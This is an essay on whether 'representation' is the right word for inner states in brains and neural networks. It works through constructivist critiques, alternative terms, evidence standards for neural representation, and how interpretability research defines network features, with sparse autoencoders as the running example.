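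Peschl and Riegler (1999), in *Does Representation Need Reality?*, express the idea in formulas. They use two German words for reality. *Realität*, or R, is the world as it is in itself, and *Wirklichkeit*, or W, is the world that a person experiences. On the traditional view, W = f(R): experience depends on the world, though the function f may distort it. On their view, W = f(W, E, P). The next state of the system depends on its present state, on its background experience E, which determines what states are possible next, and on perturbations P, the disturbances that reach it through the senses. R does not appear. Their argument against reference is roughly this:

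1. The brain contains feedback, so its next state depends on its present state as well as on the input.
2. So the same state of the environment can lead to different brain states at different times.
3. So brain states have no stable relation to states of the environment.
4. So they do not refer to the environment, and researchers need not look for cells whose activity correlates with outside events.

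The formula removes R mainly by renaming its effects as perturbations, P. Perturbations depend on what happens in the environment, so one can write P = g(R), where g describes the sense organs. The formula then becomes W = f(W, E, g(R)), which includes R again. Peschl and Riegler admit that the environment selects which of the possible next states occurs. They defend leaving out R by arguing that observers cannot step outside their own experience to find out what perturbations really are. This defence repeats the argument about comparison, and closure does not strengthen it.

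Feedback could still make the relation between brain and world so unstable that no brain state referred to anything. A very small system shows that it needn't. Suppose a unit has a state s, which is 0 or 1, and receives an input x, which is also 0 or 1. At each step its new state is s′ = s XOR x. XOR, short for "exclusive or", gives 1 if the two numbers differ and 0 if they are the same. An input of 1 therefore flips the state, and an input of 0 leaves it alone. Starting from 0, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 have these effects:

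| Input x | Old state s | New state s′ | Number of 1s so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The first two steps of the argument are true of this unit. Either input, 0 or 1, can lead to either state, and if fair coin tosses determine the inputs, the state is uncorrelated with the present input from the second input onwards. But the third step is false, because the unit has a stable relation to the world, though to the history of its inputs rather than to the latest one. Each 1 flips the state, so after n inputs the state is x₁ XOR x₂ XOR … XOR xₙ, which is 1 when the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 when it is even.

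Feedback lets a unit keep track of something it isn't currently detecting. Suppose a storeroom has one door and one caretaker, who starts outside. A light beam across the door sends the unit a 1 each time the caretaker passes. The signal is the same in both directions, so the current input can't show where the caretaker is. The unit's state can, because it starts at 0 and flips with each 1. A lamp that is on whenever the state is 1 will light the room only when the caretaker is inside. If the beam misses the caretaker once, the state will be wrong, and the lamp will be on when the room is empty and off when it is occupied, until the beam misses again.

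The unit's code depends on its starting state, as a defender of closure could point out. If the unit had started at 1, then 1 would have gone with an even count. The code is therefore relative to the system, as Peschl and Riegler say representations are, but it is still stable. A defender could also say that feedback in a brain, unlike in an XOR unit, might jumble the past beyond recovery, and the example cannot rule this out. It shows only that feedback is compatible with stable reference, so researchers have to find out what a given brain state tracks.

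Peschl and Riegler's own evidence supports the same conclusion. They cite colour constancy as a reason to doubt that experience refers to the world in a fixed way. White paper looks white both in daylight and under a yellowish lamp, although different light reaches the eye. The visual system takes the lighting into account, so its response to the same light varies with the context. This makes its relation to the paper more stable than if it responded to the light alone. Their comparison of the brain to an animal hit with a fly swatter is also one-sided. They observe that the same blow affects a fly and an elephant differently, so the effect depends on the animal's structure. But it also depends on the blow, since a gentler one would affect the fly differently.

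### Fitting the world without matching it

Radical constructivists explain why knowledge is so often useful without claiming that it matches the world. They say that it is viable, meaning that it has worked within the constraints met so far. Von Glasersfeld contrasts paint that matches a wall, which must be the same colour, with a key that fits a lock. Keys of many shapes can open the same door, so a key that works is not a picture of the lock.

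In *Piaget's Legacy*, von Glasersfeld argues that an organism that survives has learned nothing about the constraints that killed others. He compares it to a pebble small enough to fall through a screen for grading gravel, which learns nothing about the screen that holds back the rest. He is arguing against the biologist Konrad Lorenz, who held that adapting to a condition of the environment means acquiring information about it. Theories are likewise viable when they do what people expect of them, and several incompatible theories may be viable at once.

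The screen is a good example of succeeding without a picture, but a less convincing example of learning nothing. Suppose the pebbles are round, and one 8 millimetres wide falls through while one 11 millimetres wide does not. The holes must then be between 8 and 11 millimetres across. A single pebble lacks the information needed to infer this because it has no record of its own size or of what happened to the others. People do keep records of failures. In Piaget's theory, as von Glasersfeld explains it, an infant changes a way of acting only when the expected result fails to occur, so the infant learns from failures and experiences successes as well.

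Von Glasersfeld comes close to accepting this when he writes that the only aspect of the "real" world that enters experience is its constraints. Wallin objects that someone who can find out what the world is *not* like already knows something about it, and that an experience we had made up ourselves could not contradict our expectations. She sees little difference between von Glasersfeld's position and Karl Popper's view that science advances by refuting theories about the real world.

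Constructivists reply that we can describe a failure only in the concepts we used to build the thing that failed. A bricklayer who has only bricks finds that every doorway needs an arch, and may take this limitation of bricks for a law of nature. Similarly, people supply the concepts "width" and "millimetre" when they describe which pebbles fall through a screen. This is a useful warning against mistaking the limits of our concepts for limits of the world. But the bricklayer can discover the mistake by trying a steel beam, which makes the arch unnecessary, though something must still hold up the wall. Likewise, the units people choose for measuring a pebble don't affect whether it falls through the screen.

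Constraints do leave many possibilities open. Round pebbles could not show whether the holes are round or square. Von Glasersfeld (2001), in *The Radical Constructivist View of Science*, borrows an image from Albert Einstein, who compared the physicist to a man trying to understand a watch he cannot open. The man can imagine a mechanism that would explain the ticking and the movement of the hands, but he can never be sure it is the only one. This is a good reason to be modest about theories, but the man still knows something about the watch, since he can exclude any mechanism that would make the hands stand still. For the same reason, viability is compatible with a partial structural correspondence. If a rat finds its way by the connections between its place cells, a set of connections that survives much use will probably reflect some of the layout.

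### Is viability just confirmation?

Suchting thinks constructivism is mostly an old theory in new words. In his translation, "adapted" means confirmed, a "scheme" is a theory, a "perturbation" is a result that counts against it, and "accommodation" is changing the theory. He concludes that the supposed revolution is ordinary empiricism, the view that people test their beliefs against experience.

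Von Glasersfeld's *Knowing without Metaphysics* traces the idea that science predicts experiences without describing reality to Andreas Osiander's preface to Copernicus and to Cardinal Bellarmine, who each wanted to protect religious doctrine from astronomy. The constructivist and empiricist vocabularies are not quite equivalent, because many empiricists take repeated confirmation as a reason to think a theory is at least partly true, and constructivists do not. This difference comes from the argument about comparison, so the case for using the word "viable" depends on that argument.

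The claim that reality itself is a construction is harder to defend. Suchting asks who does the constructing. If everything a person knows is a construction, the person is presumably one too and needs another constructor, and so on without end. If instead there is a constructor that nobody constructed, it is unclear why there could not also be an apple that nobody constructed. *Knowing without Metaphysics* partly answers this by saying that people construct the self they experience, which is different from the thing that does the experiencing. But constructivists then accept that something exists apart from anyone's construction, after saying that nobody could know about such a thing.

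Other people pose a similar problem for radical constructivism. In the 1989 article that Suchting examines, von Glasersfeld describes a small child who first treats kittens like teddy bears. When the kittens react unexpectedly, the child begins to ascribe sight, hearing and eventually pain to them, and later ascribes plans and intentions to people. Suchting considers this circular, because the child must already be able to distinguish kittens from toys to explain the difference. That seems unfair, since a child could notice that some furry things move by themselves before having any idea why. Suchting has a better case against the statement that a person's experience *always* includes interaction with others, because the child is supposed to start without any concept of them. If the others are really there from the beginning, they are not merely the child's constructions.

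Suchting concludes that constructivism is largely unintelligible, confused where it is intelligible, and unsupported by argument. In *Constructivism Reconstructed*, von Glasersfeld replied that this method of criticism would work best on readers who could not consult the original article. Suchting's conclusion is too harsh, because constructivism is clear enough to contradict Lorenz and makes some false claims about nerves. Suchting's claim that experience is the means of knowledge, not its object, is a stronger objection, because the constructivist argument about comparison depends on denying it.

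### Codes that nobody wrote

Von Glasersfeld accepts some uses of the word. Computer scientists may say "representation" when they mean the way they have coded something in a computer, because the original is in their own heads. Neurophysiologists may say that an event in the brain represents an activity of the mind. In both cases someone has access to both sides of the relation. The exemption for programmers also fits a principle he takes from the philosopher Giambattista Vico, who wrote in 1710 that people can know only what they have made. A programmer who has decided that 1000 will stand for the number 8 knows what it stands for.

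Engineers made decisions like this about an image classifier's input and output when they encoded each pixel's brightness as a number and chose which output unit would stand for "Siamese cat". But training set the weights in between, and nobody decided that some unit in the middle would respond to floppy ears. The engineers made the network without knowing its code. Suchting uses a similar case against Vico, pointing out that Galileo built telescopes good enough for great discoveries when hardly anything was known about their optics. The programmers' exemption therefore covers a trained network's input and output but not the layers between.

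The neurophysiologists' exemption may cover more, because it requires only that a researcher can observe both things, even if nobody wrote the code. Someone studying the network can look at the photographs and the activations, so both are part of that person's experience. The match with neurophysiology isn't exact, because von Glasersfeld has in mind activities of the mind, which people can report, and it is doubtful that an image classifier has any. The researcher has to relate the activations to ears in photographs instead. But von Glasersfeld allows observers to relate an organism to its environment, and there seems to be no reason to forbid the same for a network. A constructivist could thus accept that a unit represents floppy ears, as a statement about two things the researcher has compared.

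Such a constructivist would still deny that the category "floppy ears" belongs to the network. Peschl and Riegler complain of a "PacMan syndrome" in computer models of living things, whose designers label one pixel "food" and another "enemy". The simulated creature gains energy from the first and loses health to the second, but the designers decided what counts as food. A researcher who calls a unit a floppy-ear detector may also be imposing a category, if the later layers respond to something in the unit's activity that has little to do with ears. Researchers who aren't constructivists can take this warning seriously too, and can check whether the label fits by examining what the later layers do with the unit.

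## What would be lost by using another word?

Critics of the word "representation" still need a word for the state of a person who remembers a street or imagines a house. Some have proposed other words, while others keep "representation" but change their account of what such a state is.

Three ordinary cases help to compare the proposals, and people comfortably say "represents" in all of them. A walker at dusk takes a rope for a snake and jumps back, so the walker's state is wrong about the thing on the path. Someone at home plans a route across town, and the planner's state is about streets that are out of sight. A sleeper dreams of a room that may never have existed.

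### Presentations and constructs

As well as "presentation", von Glasersfeld uses "re-presentation", with a hyphen to stress the sense of presenting something again. In *Abstraction, Re-Presentation, and Reflection* (1991), he defines it as regenerating an earlier experience and distinguishes it from recognition. People can recognise acquaintances whom they couldn't describe from memory, and they understand many words that don't occur to them when they speak. Von Glasersfeld compares a concept to a program for assembling an experience. When someone recognises a car, the senses supply the material and the person only has to pick out what fits the program. To re-present the car, the person must also generate a substitute for that material, which takes more effort.

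This describes the dream and the plan well. Someone planning a route goes through familiar turns in advance, and the route can be new because people can recombine pieces of experience, as when they imagine a man with two heads. The dreamer assembles a room in a similar way. Von Glasersfeld cites Silvio Ceccato's remark that people visualise only as much of an object as the dream requires, so a dreamed room might have no definite number of windows.

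The case of the walker who takes a rope for a snake is harder to explain in these terms. The walker recognises a snake because enough of what is visible fits the program for one. Only a later experience that doesn't fit could make this a mistake, such as prodding the thing with a stick and seeing that it doesn't move. If the walker runs away and never comes back, no such experience occurs, but most people would still say that the walker was wrong. Von Glasersfeld would probably accept this consequence, since he denies that anyone can compare an experience with the rope itself.

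But "re-presentation" has the same problem of comparison. Von Glasersfeld says that there has to be "some isomorphism" between a re-presentation and what it reconstructs, at least in the aspects that matter to the person. Suppose the planner remembers a green door on a corner where the door was red. The earlier experience is over, so the planner cannot compare the memory with it. If the impossibility of comparison is a reason to avoid "representation", it is also a reason to avoid "re-presentation".

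"Mental construct" is already a common phrase in psychology. Von Glasersfeld uses "construct" in passing for things that people build up in experience, but doesn't offer it as a replacement for "representation". The word is attractive because it doesn't suggest a copy, but it does suggest a mind that builds things, which makes it awkward for a rat's place cells or a layer of a network. Psychologists who design tests also use "construct" for a theoretical variable, such as intelligence or anxiety, that they infer from people's scores. In 1955 the psychologist George Kelly used "personal construct" for the contrasts, such as friendly and hostile, that people use to anticipate events. A report that "the study examined the construct of danger" could therefore be about something in the walker's mind or about a variable in the psychologist's theory.

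A more serious drawback is that the phrase describes how a state was formed but not what it is about. If all perception is construction, the walker constructs a snake at dusk and a rope the next morning, and calling both constructs doesn't show that one is a mistake. To describe the planner's state, we have to call it a construct *of* the town, and "of" then means what "represents" meant before.

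Peschl and Riegler keep the word "representation" but make it relative to the system, so a state matters for what it does in the system and need not correspond to an outside event. This makes the dream easy to describe, because no outside room is needed. But the state that makes the walker jump is then just the system's response to a disturbance, and that response would count as a mistake only if it stopped being viable.

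### What does the walker expect?

The psychologist Mark Bickhard also keeps the word, but rejects the idea that representation is basically a kind of code. His *World Mirroring versus World Making* (1992) starts from Morse code. Three dots stand for the letter S, and they get their content from S, which already has a use in writing. The letter may in turn get its content from a speech sound. Such a chain can't go on forever, so some element, X, must have content of its own. If X is also a code, we can't say what it stands for. X can't get its content from another representation, because it is supposed to be the foundation, and "X stands for X" is empty. Nor can X get its content from an object such as a desk, which has none.

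On this view, a code works because its users already know both the symbols and what they stand for. A telegraph operator knows the dots and the letter, but a perceiver knows the desk only by perceiving it. This is a good argument against the idea that a brain state is about a desk merely because it corresponds to the desk. It is weaker against Millikan's and Shea's theories, which don't rely on content borrowed from what a user already knows.

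In Bickhard's own account, according to Bielecka and Miłkowski in *Representationalism and Rationality*, basic representations guide an agent's actions, and the agent must be able to recognise when an action it anticipated fails. The walker may expect the thing on the path to slither away from a stick, and is wrong if it lies still. The planner's route is a chain of such expectations, for example that turning left at the church will bring the bridge into view. The dream fits this account less well because the sleeper cannot act on the room, although someone in a dream may expect a door to open.

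Bickhard's requirement that the agent can notice failure is strict. Bielecka and Miłkowski quote Fodor, who says that he and Macbeth can both mistake something else for a dagger and later find out, but a frog that snaps at pellets has no way to tell them from flies. If Fodor is right about frogs, a frog may not represent flies at all under this requirement. Anticipations also face the same difficulty as predictions, because checking one against the next input doesn't make it about a snake.

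### Neutral names for inner states

Other proposals try to name the inner state without settling what it is about. Markman and Dietrich (2000), in *In Defense of Representation*, thought that most opponents of representation really objected to particular kinds of it. They suggested "mediating state" as a general term that both sides could accept, as two ornithologists who disagree about eagles might at least agree that there are birds. A system has mediating states if it meets four conditions:

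1. It has changing internal states, including goals.
2. It has an environment that changes too.
3. Information flows from the environment into the system and back out.
4. Processes inside the system use the information to achieve its goals.

The fourth condition excludes a sunburn, which carries information about the sun that the body doesn't use. A mediating state may also last, be discrete, have parts that combine, be abstract or be governed by rules, but none of these five properties is required. Researchers can then argue about which of these properties a mediating state must have to explain a particular ability, instead of whether the brain has "representations".

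A thermostat has mediating states and can make errors. If someone holds a match under it in a freezing room, it behaves as though the room were hot. Markman and Dietrich don't require it to be able to correct the error, so their standard is much lower than Bickhard's. They explain error with the example of someone who wakes at night and mistakes a pile of clothes for a dog. They write D\* for the simple visual features that become active and E\* for whatever conditions activate them. They set Prob(E\* | D\*) = 1, which means that whenever the features are active, conditions that activate them are present. The judgement "dog" draws on these features but is less reliable, and it can be false.

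The same applies to the rope. The walker's visual system correctly detects a dark, curved shape, and the mistake is in judging it to be a snake. But because E\* covers whatever activates the features, the equation is nearly true by definition. It also doesn't explain why the judgement means "snake" and not "snake or rope at dusk". Markman and Dietrich say they aren't offering a theory of content, so their term can account for the rope only if something else determines what the judgement means. Their term applies more easily to the route, because the planner has information about the town and uses it to get somewhere. It probably doesn't apply to the dream, because the sleeper isn't using the dream to achieve a goal and an invented room carries no information about a real one.

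Krakauer and Ramsey's "causal mediator" requires even less. A causal mediator is a state through which one event affects another, as the walker's brain state connects the sight of the rope with the jump. The idea goes back at least to Ramsey's 2007 book. According to Tonneau's *Metaphor and Truth* (2011), that book likened several uses of "representation" to reception, transduction or causal mediation. Researchers who use the term make no claim about what a state is about, so it appeals to people who think neuroscientists haven't justified such claims.

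Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, adopted "learned transformation" for artificial networks because "representation" has two meanings in this field. AI researchers use the word for a pattern of activation with some function in the network, while philosophers of science use it for a relation between a model and the thing it models. In a three-layer network that computes T₃(T₂(T₁(x))) from an input x, each T is a learned transformation. The phrase is exact but covers less than "representation", because it refers to the steps of the calculation and not the activations they produce, and it doesn't suit an untrained network.

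With the new term, Duede could ask whether the transformations also represent anything in the philosophers' sense, without the choice of word deciding the answer. The numbers in a network's input and output do, because people chose what they stand for. For the layers in between, Duede found no good general reason to think that individual units or weights stand for individual aspects of the world. He compared trained networks to highly idealised models, such as simulations of a flowing liquid that use particles hopping between points on a grid. Such a simulation gets the large-scale flow roughly right, but it would be a mistake to read its details as facts about the liquid. Duede added that nobody can settle the question by looking at the weights, so researchers need other evidence.

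| Term | Rope taken for a snake | Route planned at home | Room in a dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation, re-presentation | Wrong only if a later experience conflicts with it | Suits it well | Suits it well |
| Mental construct | Covers correct perceptions equally | Suits it, but doesn't say which town | Suits it well |
| System-relative representation | This system's response to a disturbance | A series of internal states | Needs no outside room |
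| Anticipation of interaction | Wrong if the expected movement doesn't come | A chain of expected results | Only expectations within the dream |
| Mediating state | Judgement false, simple features correct | Suits it if the state lasts | Probably excluded |
| Causal mediator | Explains the jump, not the mistake | Explains the turns taken later | Relevant only if the dream affects something |
| Learned transformation | For a network, wrong only by its training labels | Not designed for this | Not designed for this |

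### The job description challenge

The fact that a substitute word can't describe the walker's mistake matters only if calling it a mistake helps explain something. Ramsey turned this into a general test, the job description challenge. Anyone who calls a state a representation should be able to say what role representations play that other states don't, and why describing that role explains more than listing causes and effects would.

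On what Ramsey calls the receptor notion, a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex would then represent edges, but a gun's firing pin would also represent the position of the trigger, and rust would represent water and oxygen. We can explain how a gun works without the word "representation", and Ramsey thinks the same is true of neurons that merely relay a signal.

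*Representation Re-construed* replies that scientists don't say such things about guns, so they can't be following the receptor notion. The paper proposes that they tacitly add the condition that a state must belong to a mechanism that produces behaviour, in something they see as an organism with goals. The word "representation" then picks out the description of the state that matters to those goals. An edge-detecting cell consumes glucose and responds to boundaries, and calling it a representation of boundaries marks its response to them as what helps the animal get around. The proposal also explains borderline cases. Herbert, a robot at MIT, wandered around a laboratory collecting soda cans, and people's willingness to say that it represented the cans should depend on how far they see it as a creature with its own aims.

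This plausibly describes how scientists talk, but Ramsey's question is slightly different. The conditions concern what the speaker believes and imagines about the system. If one engineer sees Herbert as a creature and another sees it as a vacuum cleaner with an arm, only the first will use the word, even though the robot is the same.

Neuroscientists usually relate a cell in the visual cortex directly to an edge in the world, ignoring the light and the retinal activity in between. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) argues that talk of representation also gives them a convenient justification for doing so. It compares this to Ernst Mayr's distinction between two kinds of cause in biology. A bird migrates because the days are getting shorter, and also because its ancestors survived by migrating, and biologists may study either cause without the other. Calling the cell a "causal mediator"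 provides no similar reason to relate it to the edge rather than the retina. A critic could answer that scientists ought to give such a reason in each case, and that they could do so in ordinary terms, for instance by showing that the cell's response remains the same when the light changes but the edge does not.

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa object to the challenge itself. They argue that scientists should not abandon a line of research because of arguments for excluding detectors that philosophers still dispute. Their example is deep learning, whose success made many people reconsider whether representations could exist that aren't symbols and don't correspond to everyday talk of beliefs. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but the research could have gone ahead under another name.

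The challenge also applies to commands. A motor command doesn't describe anything, so it can't be false in the way that "there is a snake" can, which raises the question of why it is a representation and not just a trigger. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, answers that it must contribute to an outcome in a way that doesn't depend on any one behaviour. For example, a brain state might help a person grasp a cup whether the arm starts on the left or the right, and even if someone bumps the elbow. The state's content, "get the cup", helps to explain why different movements lead to the same outcome. A state that always produces the same twitch doesn't contribute to an outcome in this way. Ward concludes that researchers should be much more sparing in attributing content to such states.

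### Four kinds of evidence

If "representation" does mean something that other words don't, researchers need to know what evidence shows that a brain state is a representation. *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) identified four things neuroscientists try to establish. The later journal version by Pohl and colleagues calls them dimensions for comparing studies, and illustrates them with a person who looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. Let s be an apple's ripeness, r the brain's response and n some other feature, such as the colour of the packaging.

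| Dimension | What it means | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The response reveals how ripe the apple is | I(s;r) / H(s) |
| Specificity | Ripeness accounts for most changes in the response | I(s;r) / H(r) |
| Invariance | Other features make no difference to the response | 1 − I(n;r given s) / H(r given s) |
| Functionality | Later processes use the response | Tested causally |

H, the entropy, measures how uncertain something is. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. I, the mutual information, is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose half the apples are ripe, so H(s) = 1, and the response has four equally frequent levels, so H(r) = 2. Levels 1 and 2 occur only with unripe apples, and levels 3 and 4 only with ripe ones. The response then reveals ripeness completely, so I(s;r) = 1 and sensitivity is 1. Specificity is only 1/2, because ripeness leaves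 two equally likely levels. Suppose also that the packaging comes in two colours unrelated to ripeness. Invariance is 0 if the colour determines which of the two levels occurs, and 1 if random noise does.

The results depend on which features the researchers consider. If the red apples of some variety tend to be ripe and the green ones don't, a response to redness looks like a response to ripeness, and only an experiment that also includes ripe green apples can separate the two. Carrying information also doesn't establish functionality, since activity may spill over into a neighbouring area that carries the information but plays no part in the decision. Pohl and colleagues consider only representations that carry information about the actual world. They say that imaginings, hypothetical reasoning and goals can occur independently of it, so their framework excludes the dream and much of the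 planning.

Krakauer and Ramsey object that this sort of evidence doesn't show that neural representations exist. According to Sprevak and Fallon, they want a higher standard, based for example on how higher-level computations use the state. They don't deny that people represent things, and PhilEvents' *Representations in Minds, Brains, and AI* (2026) lists their talk as "Mental Representation without Neural Representation". Krakauer thinks science has to explain representation, which he says people need for deliberate thought about black holes or Narnia, whereas an arctic fox can live well on ice without wondering what ice is.

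A variation on the apple example supports them. Suppose Ann and Ben both have a response with the four levels, and both eat an apple whenever level 3 or 4 occurs. In Ann's brain these levels occur for ripe apples, and in Ben's they occur for unripe ones. The two responses have the same sensitivity, specificity and invariance, because these are measured by mutual information, which depends only on how well one thing predicts another. Both responses are also functional. Yet Ben eats all the unripe apples and leaves all the ripe ones. If his response misrepresents the apples, it does so because he treats levels 3 and 4 as signs of ripeness, so researchers need to know what the response is used *as*, not only that it is used.

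"Causal mediator" doesn't capture the difference either, because it applies to both responses. Krakauer and Ramsey could describe the difference by adding that unripe apples make Ben eat and that eating them is bad for him. That description is accurate but longer than "his brain takes unripe apples for ripe ones". The shorter version adds more than convenience only if it also helps to predict what Ben will do next.

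The philosopher Ken Aizawa thinks the debate has concentrated on too narrow a type of evidence. In *The Evidence for Representations*, his alternative is abduction, which means inferring a hypothesis because it explains some evidence. In 1948, for example, Edward Tolman proposed that rats have cognitive maps, because this would explain how they found their way through mazes. He had not recorded from any cells, and John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from what are now called place cells only in 1971. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner had objected that psychologists invent ideas with just the properties needed to account for behaviour. Aizawa replies that scientists can't dismiss abduction in general, because Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used it in their Nobel Prize-winning work.

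People often equate abduction with inference to the best explanation, but Aizawa does not. Inference to the best explanation promises a way of choosing between rival hypotheses, and abduction as he understands it does not. This makes it less useful against Krakauer and Ramsey. They agree that something inside the rat explains its behaviour, and the dispute is over whether to call it a map or a causal mediator. Aizawa also acknowledges that nobody has yet explained how researchers should combine evidence from behaviour with recordings from cells. (Sprevak and Fallon report a related proposal by Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan, who would drop the emphasis on what single neurons encode and look for "latent structures" that govern the behaviour of the whole animal and could take many physical forms.)

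### Learning from mistakes

Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski argue that rational behaviour can't be explained without misrepresentation. In their example, a student called Alice waits at a stop for the 9:05 bus to the university. There is no timetable, and she doesn't know that the service ended the day before. Their argument, applied to her, is:

1. Alice is rational, in the modest sense that she chooses suitable means to her goals.
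2. If she is rational and represents her situation well enough, she will choose means that are likely to work.
3. Waiting for a cancelled bus is not likely to work.
4. So she doesn't represent her situation well enough.

Bielecka and Miłkowski's conclusion is slightly weaker than they need, because someone who knows nothing about buses also fails to represent the situation well enough. Alice goes to the right stop at the right time, which points to a false representation because doing so is sensible for someone who believes the bus is coming and pointless for anyone else. They add that language isn't necessary. A dog that digs for a bone its owner has already removed is in the same position as Alice.

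A supporter of causal mediators could say that earlier bus rides left a trace in Alice's brain and that the trace makes her wait. This explains why she waits, but not why a phone message about the cancellation, a remark from a neighbour and a notice on the pole would all make her leave. These have little in common physically, but from each she would learn that the bus isn't coming, which contradicts what she believes. One could list their effects separately, but the list would be endless, and anyone who knew what Alice believed could predict each entry.

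Krakauer could accept all this, because Alice is a thinking person and he never doubted that such people have representations. Bielecka and Miłkowski therefore extend the argument to processes that people aren't aware of. People learn some skills without noticing, and they succeed more often as they learn. Bielecka and Miłkowski think the best explanation is that some inner representation becomes more accurate. They draw on Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 Good Regulator Theorem, according to which every optimal controller has a model of what it controls. But "model" here means little more than that the controller's actions vary systematically with the state of the thing it controls, which is also true of a thermostat.

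Bielecka and Miłkowski recognise that a system can adjust itself by simple feedback, without any sensitivity to what its states are about. They propose that checking a state against several sources is a stronger sign of that sensitivity. Someone wearing distorting goggles, for example, might compare what they see with what they feel and so discover that their vision is at fault, not their arm. Feedback that only reduced reaching errors wouldn't distinguish the two. If researchers found a brain process that did this kind of checking, they would have good reason to say that it treats a state as correct or incorrect, and not only that the state has causes and effects.

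### A useful word without a definition

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, thinks both sides should start by asking what talk about representations enables scientists to do. Instead, philosophers notice that scientists use this talk to explain things, assume that it works by attributing a special property to the brain, and then try to define the property.

He answers that the word lets researchers use the structure of one thing as a model for another. Someone who found an unknown computer on a beach might suppose that its electrical pulses stand for 1s and 0s, guess that it adds numbers, and look for circuits that carry out the steps of addition. Researchers did something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device with gearwheels. They worked out what a pin that moves in a slot was doing by relating it to an irregularity in the Moon's motion.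 Thinking of the pin and slot as representing this irregularity suggested both a model for the part and what to measure to test the model. Likewise, neuroscientists who suppose that place cells represent locations know which features of a maze to compare with the cells' activity.

On this account, scientists who gave up the word would lose a source of hypotheses. Calling the pin a "causal mediator" wouldn't prompt them to look at the Moon to understand a gearwheel. But they could still think of the pin as modelled on the Moon whatever they called it, so they would lose that source only if they gave up this way of thinking too. Richmond's account also doesn't require the pin to represent the Moon in any strict sense, so it explains why the word is useful without supporting Bielecka and Miłkowski's claim that the brain contains states that can be wrong.

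Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, proposes keeping the word "representation" but dropping what he calls referentialism, the view that a mental state gets its content from referring to something definite and having conditions under which it is true. He points out that psychologists hardly ever rely on content in this sense. They treat a concept as a flexible body of knowledge that differs from person to person and changes with the situation. Pesonen instead compares mental representations to scientific models. A pair of equations for predator and prey numbers leaves out most facts about foxes and rabbits and is false if taken literally, but ecologists can still draw useful conclusions from it. Similarly, for Pesonen, a mental model represents something if it supports inferences that are adequate for the person's purpose.

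Brains can't decide what their models are about the way scientists can, so Pesonen adds that people learn their mental models and select them by how well they work for the task. This account fits the planner, whose idea of the town may have the wrong distances and still lead to the right street. It also allows for reasoning about things that don't exist.

The walker is a harder case. Someone who jumps back from every rope at dusk will rarely be bitten, so the model may be entirely adequate for avoiding snakes, even if it is nearly always wrong about what is on the path. Pesonen could reply that the walker has other purposes, such as getting home or picking up a useful piece of rope, and that the model serves these badly. But a walker in a place full of snakes might sensibly decide that the rope isn't worth the risk. Jumping back would then be the right thing to do, even though there was no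 snake.

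## What is a feature of a neural network?

Interpretability researchers often say "feature" where a neuroscientist would say "representation", and they use the word both for things inside a network and for things outside it that the network detects. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples from two influential papers in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* In 2020, Chris Olah and others wrote that the early layers of an image classifier "contain features like edge or curve detectors", which are inside the network. But they also described neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features, including heads", which are outside it. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and others mostly used the word for things outside the network, as when they wrote of a neuron that would fire only for "a specific visual feature, such as the color red". But they also called curve detectors a feature, and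 described features as directions in a network's activation space.

Later writers have kept both uses. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of the field, first defines features as "interpretable properties or characteristics encoded in neurons". It gives a curve detector as an example, and in the next sentence defines features "formally" as directions.

Suppose a researcher says that a network has a feature for floppy ears. If the claim is about the vehicle, it means that some unit or pattern of activation responds strongly when a picture shows floppy ears. If the claim is about content, it means that floppy ears are among the things the network detects in pictures. If two units both respond to floppy ears, the network has two features in the first sense and one in the second. If a picture of a scarf activates one of those units, the feature in the first sense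 is active even though the picture shows no floppy ears.

### Concepts as directions

Many units respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across units instead. They usually assume the linear representation hypothesis, which says that each concept has its own direction in activation space and that an activation vector x is a weighted sum of such directions:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

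Each f is the direction for one concept, and each a is a number, zero or greater, that measures how strongly that concept is present. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give a two-dimensional example. If "dogs" has the vector (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" has (0.6, 1.8), and both weights are 1, then "dogs jump" has the vector (2.6, 1.5). Raising the weight on "jump" to 2 gives (3.2, 3.3). If these are the only two concepts, one can also recover the weights from the sum.

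Networks seem to handle far more concepts than a layer has units. According to the superposition hypothesis, they do this by using more directions than the layer has dimensions. Suppose we add a third concept, "frogs", with the vector (2.6, 1.5). The same activation vector could now come from a sentence about frogs or from one about dogs jumping. Two dimensions leave little room for extra directions, but a space with thousands of dimensions can hold a great many that are nearly perpendicular to one another, and these interfere only slightly as long as few are active at once.

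To find the directions, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. It works in two steps:

1. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list z, in which almost every number is zero: z = σ(W₁x + b₁). The function σ removes negative and, in some designs, small values.
2. A decoder multiplies each remaining number by a direction stored for that entry and adds up the results: x̂ = W₂z + b₂.

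Training adjusts the weights to keep the error ‖x − x̂‖² small while using few entries of z, either by penalizing the size of z or by keeping only its k largest entries (TopK). The stored directions form a dictionary. Researchers then look at the texts that activate an entry and label it, or have a language model do so. In 2024, for example, researchers found an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of Anthropic's models. When they increased that entry's value, the model's responses kept returning to the bridge.

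Depending on the definition, calling something a feature can commit a researcher to up to four claims: that the activations divide into parts, that the parts combine by weighted addition, that the parts are atomic (they don't divide further), and that the division is a property of the network and not of the tool used to find it.

| A feature is… | Activations divide into parts | Parts add up linearly | Parts are atomic | Division belongs to the network |
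|---|---|---|---|---|
| a property the network detects | Not implied | Not implied | Not implied | Not implied |
| a direction for one concept | For that concept only | Yes | Not implied | Yes |
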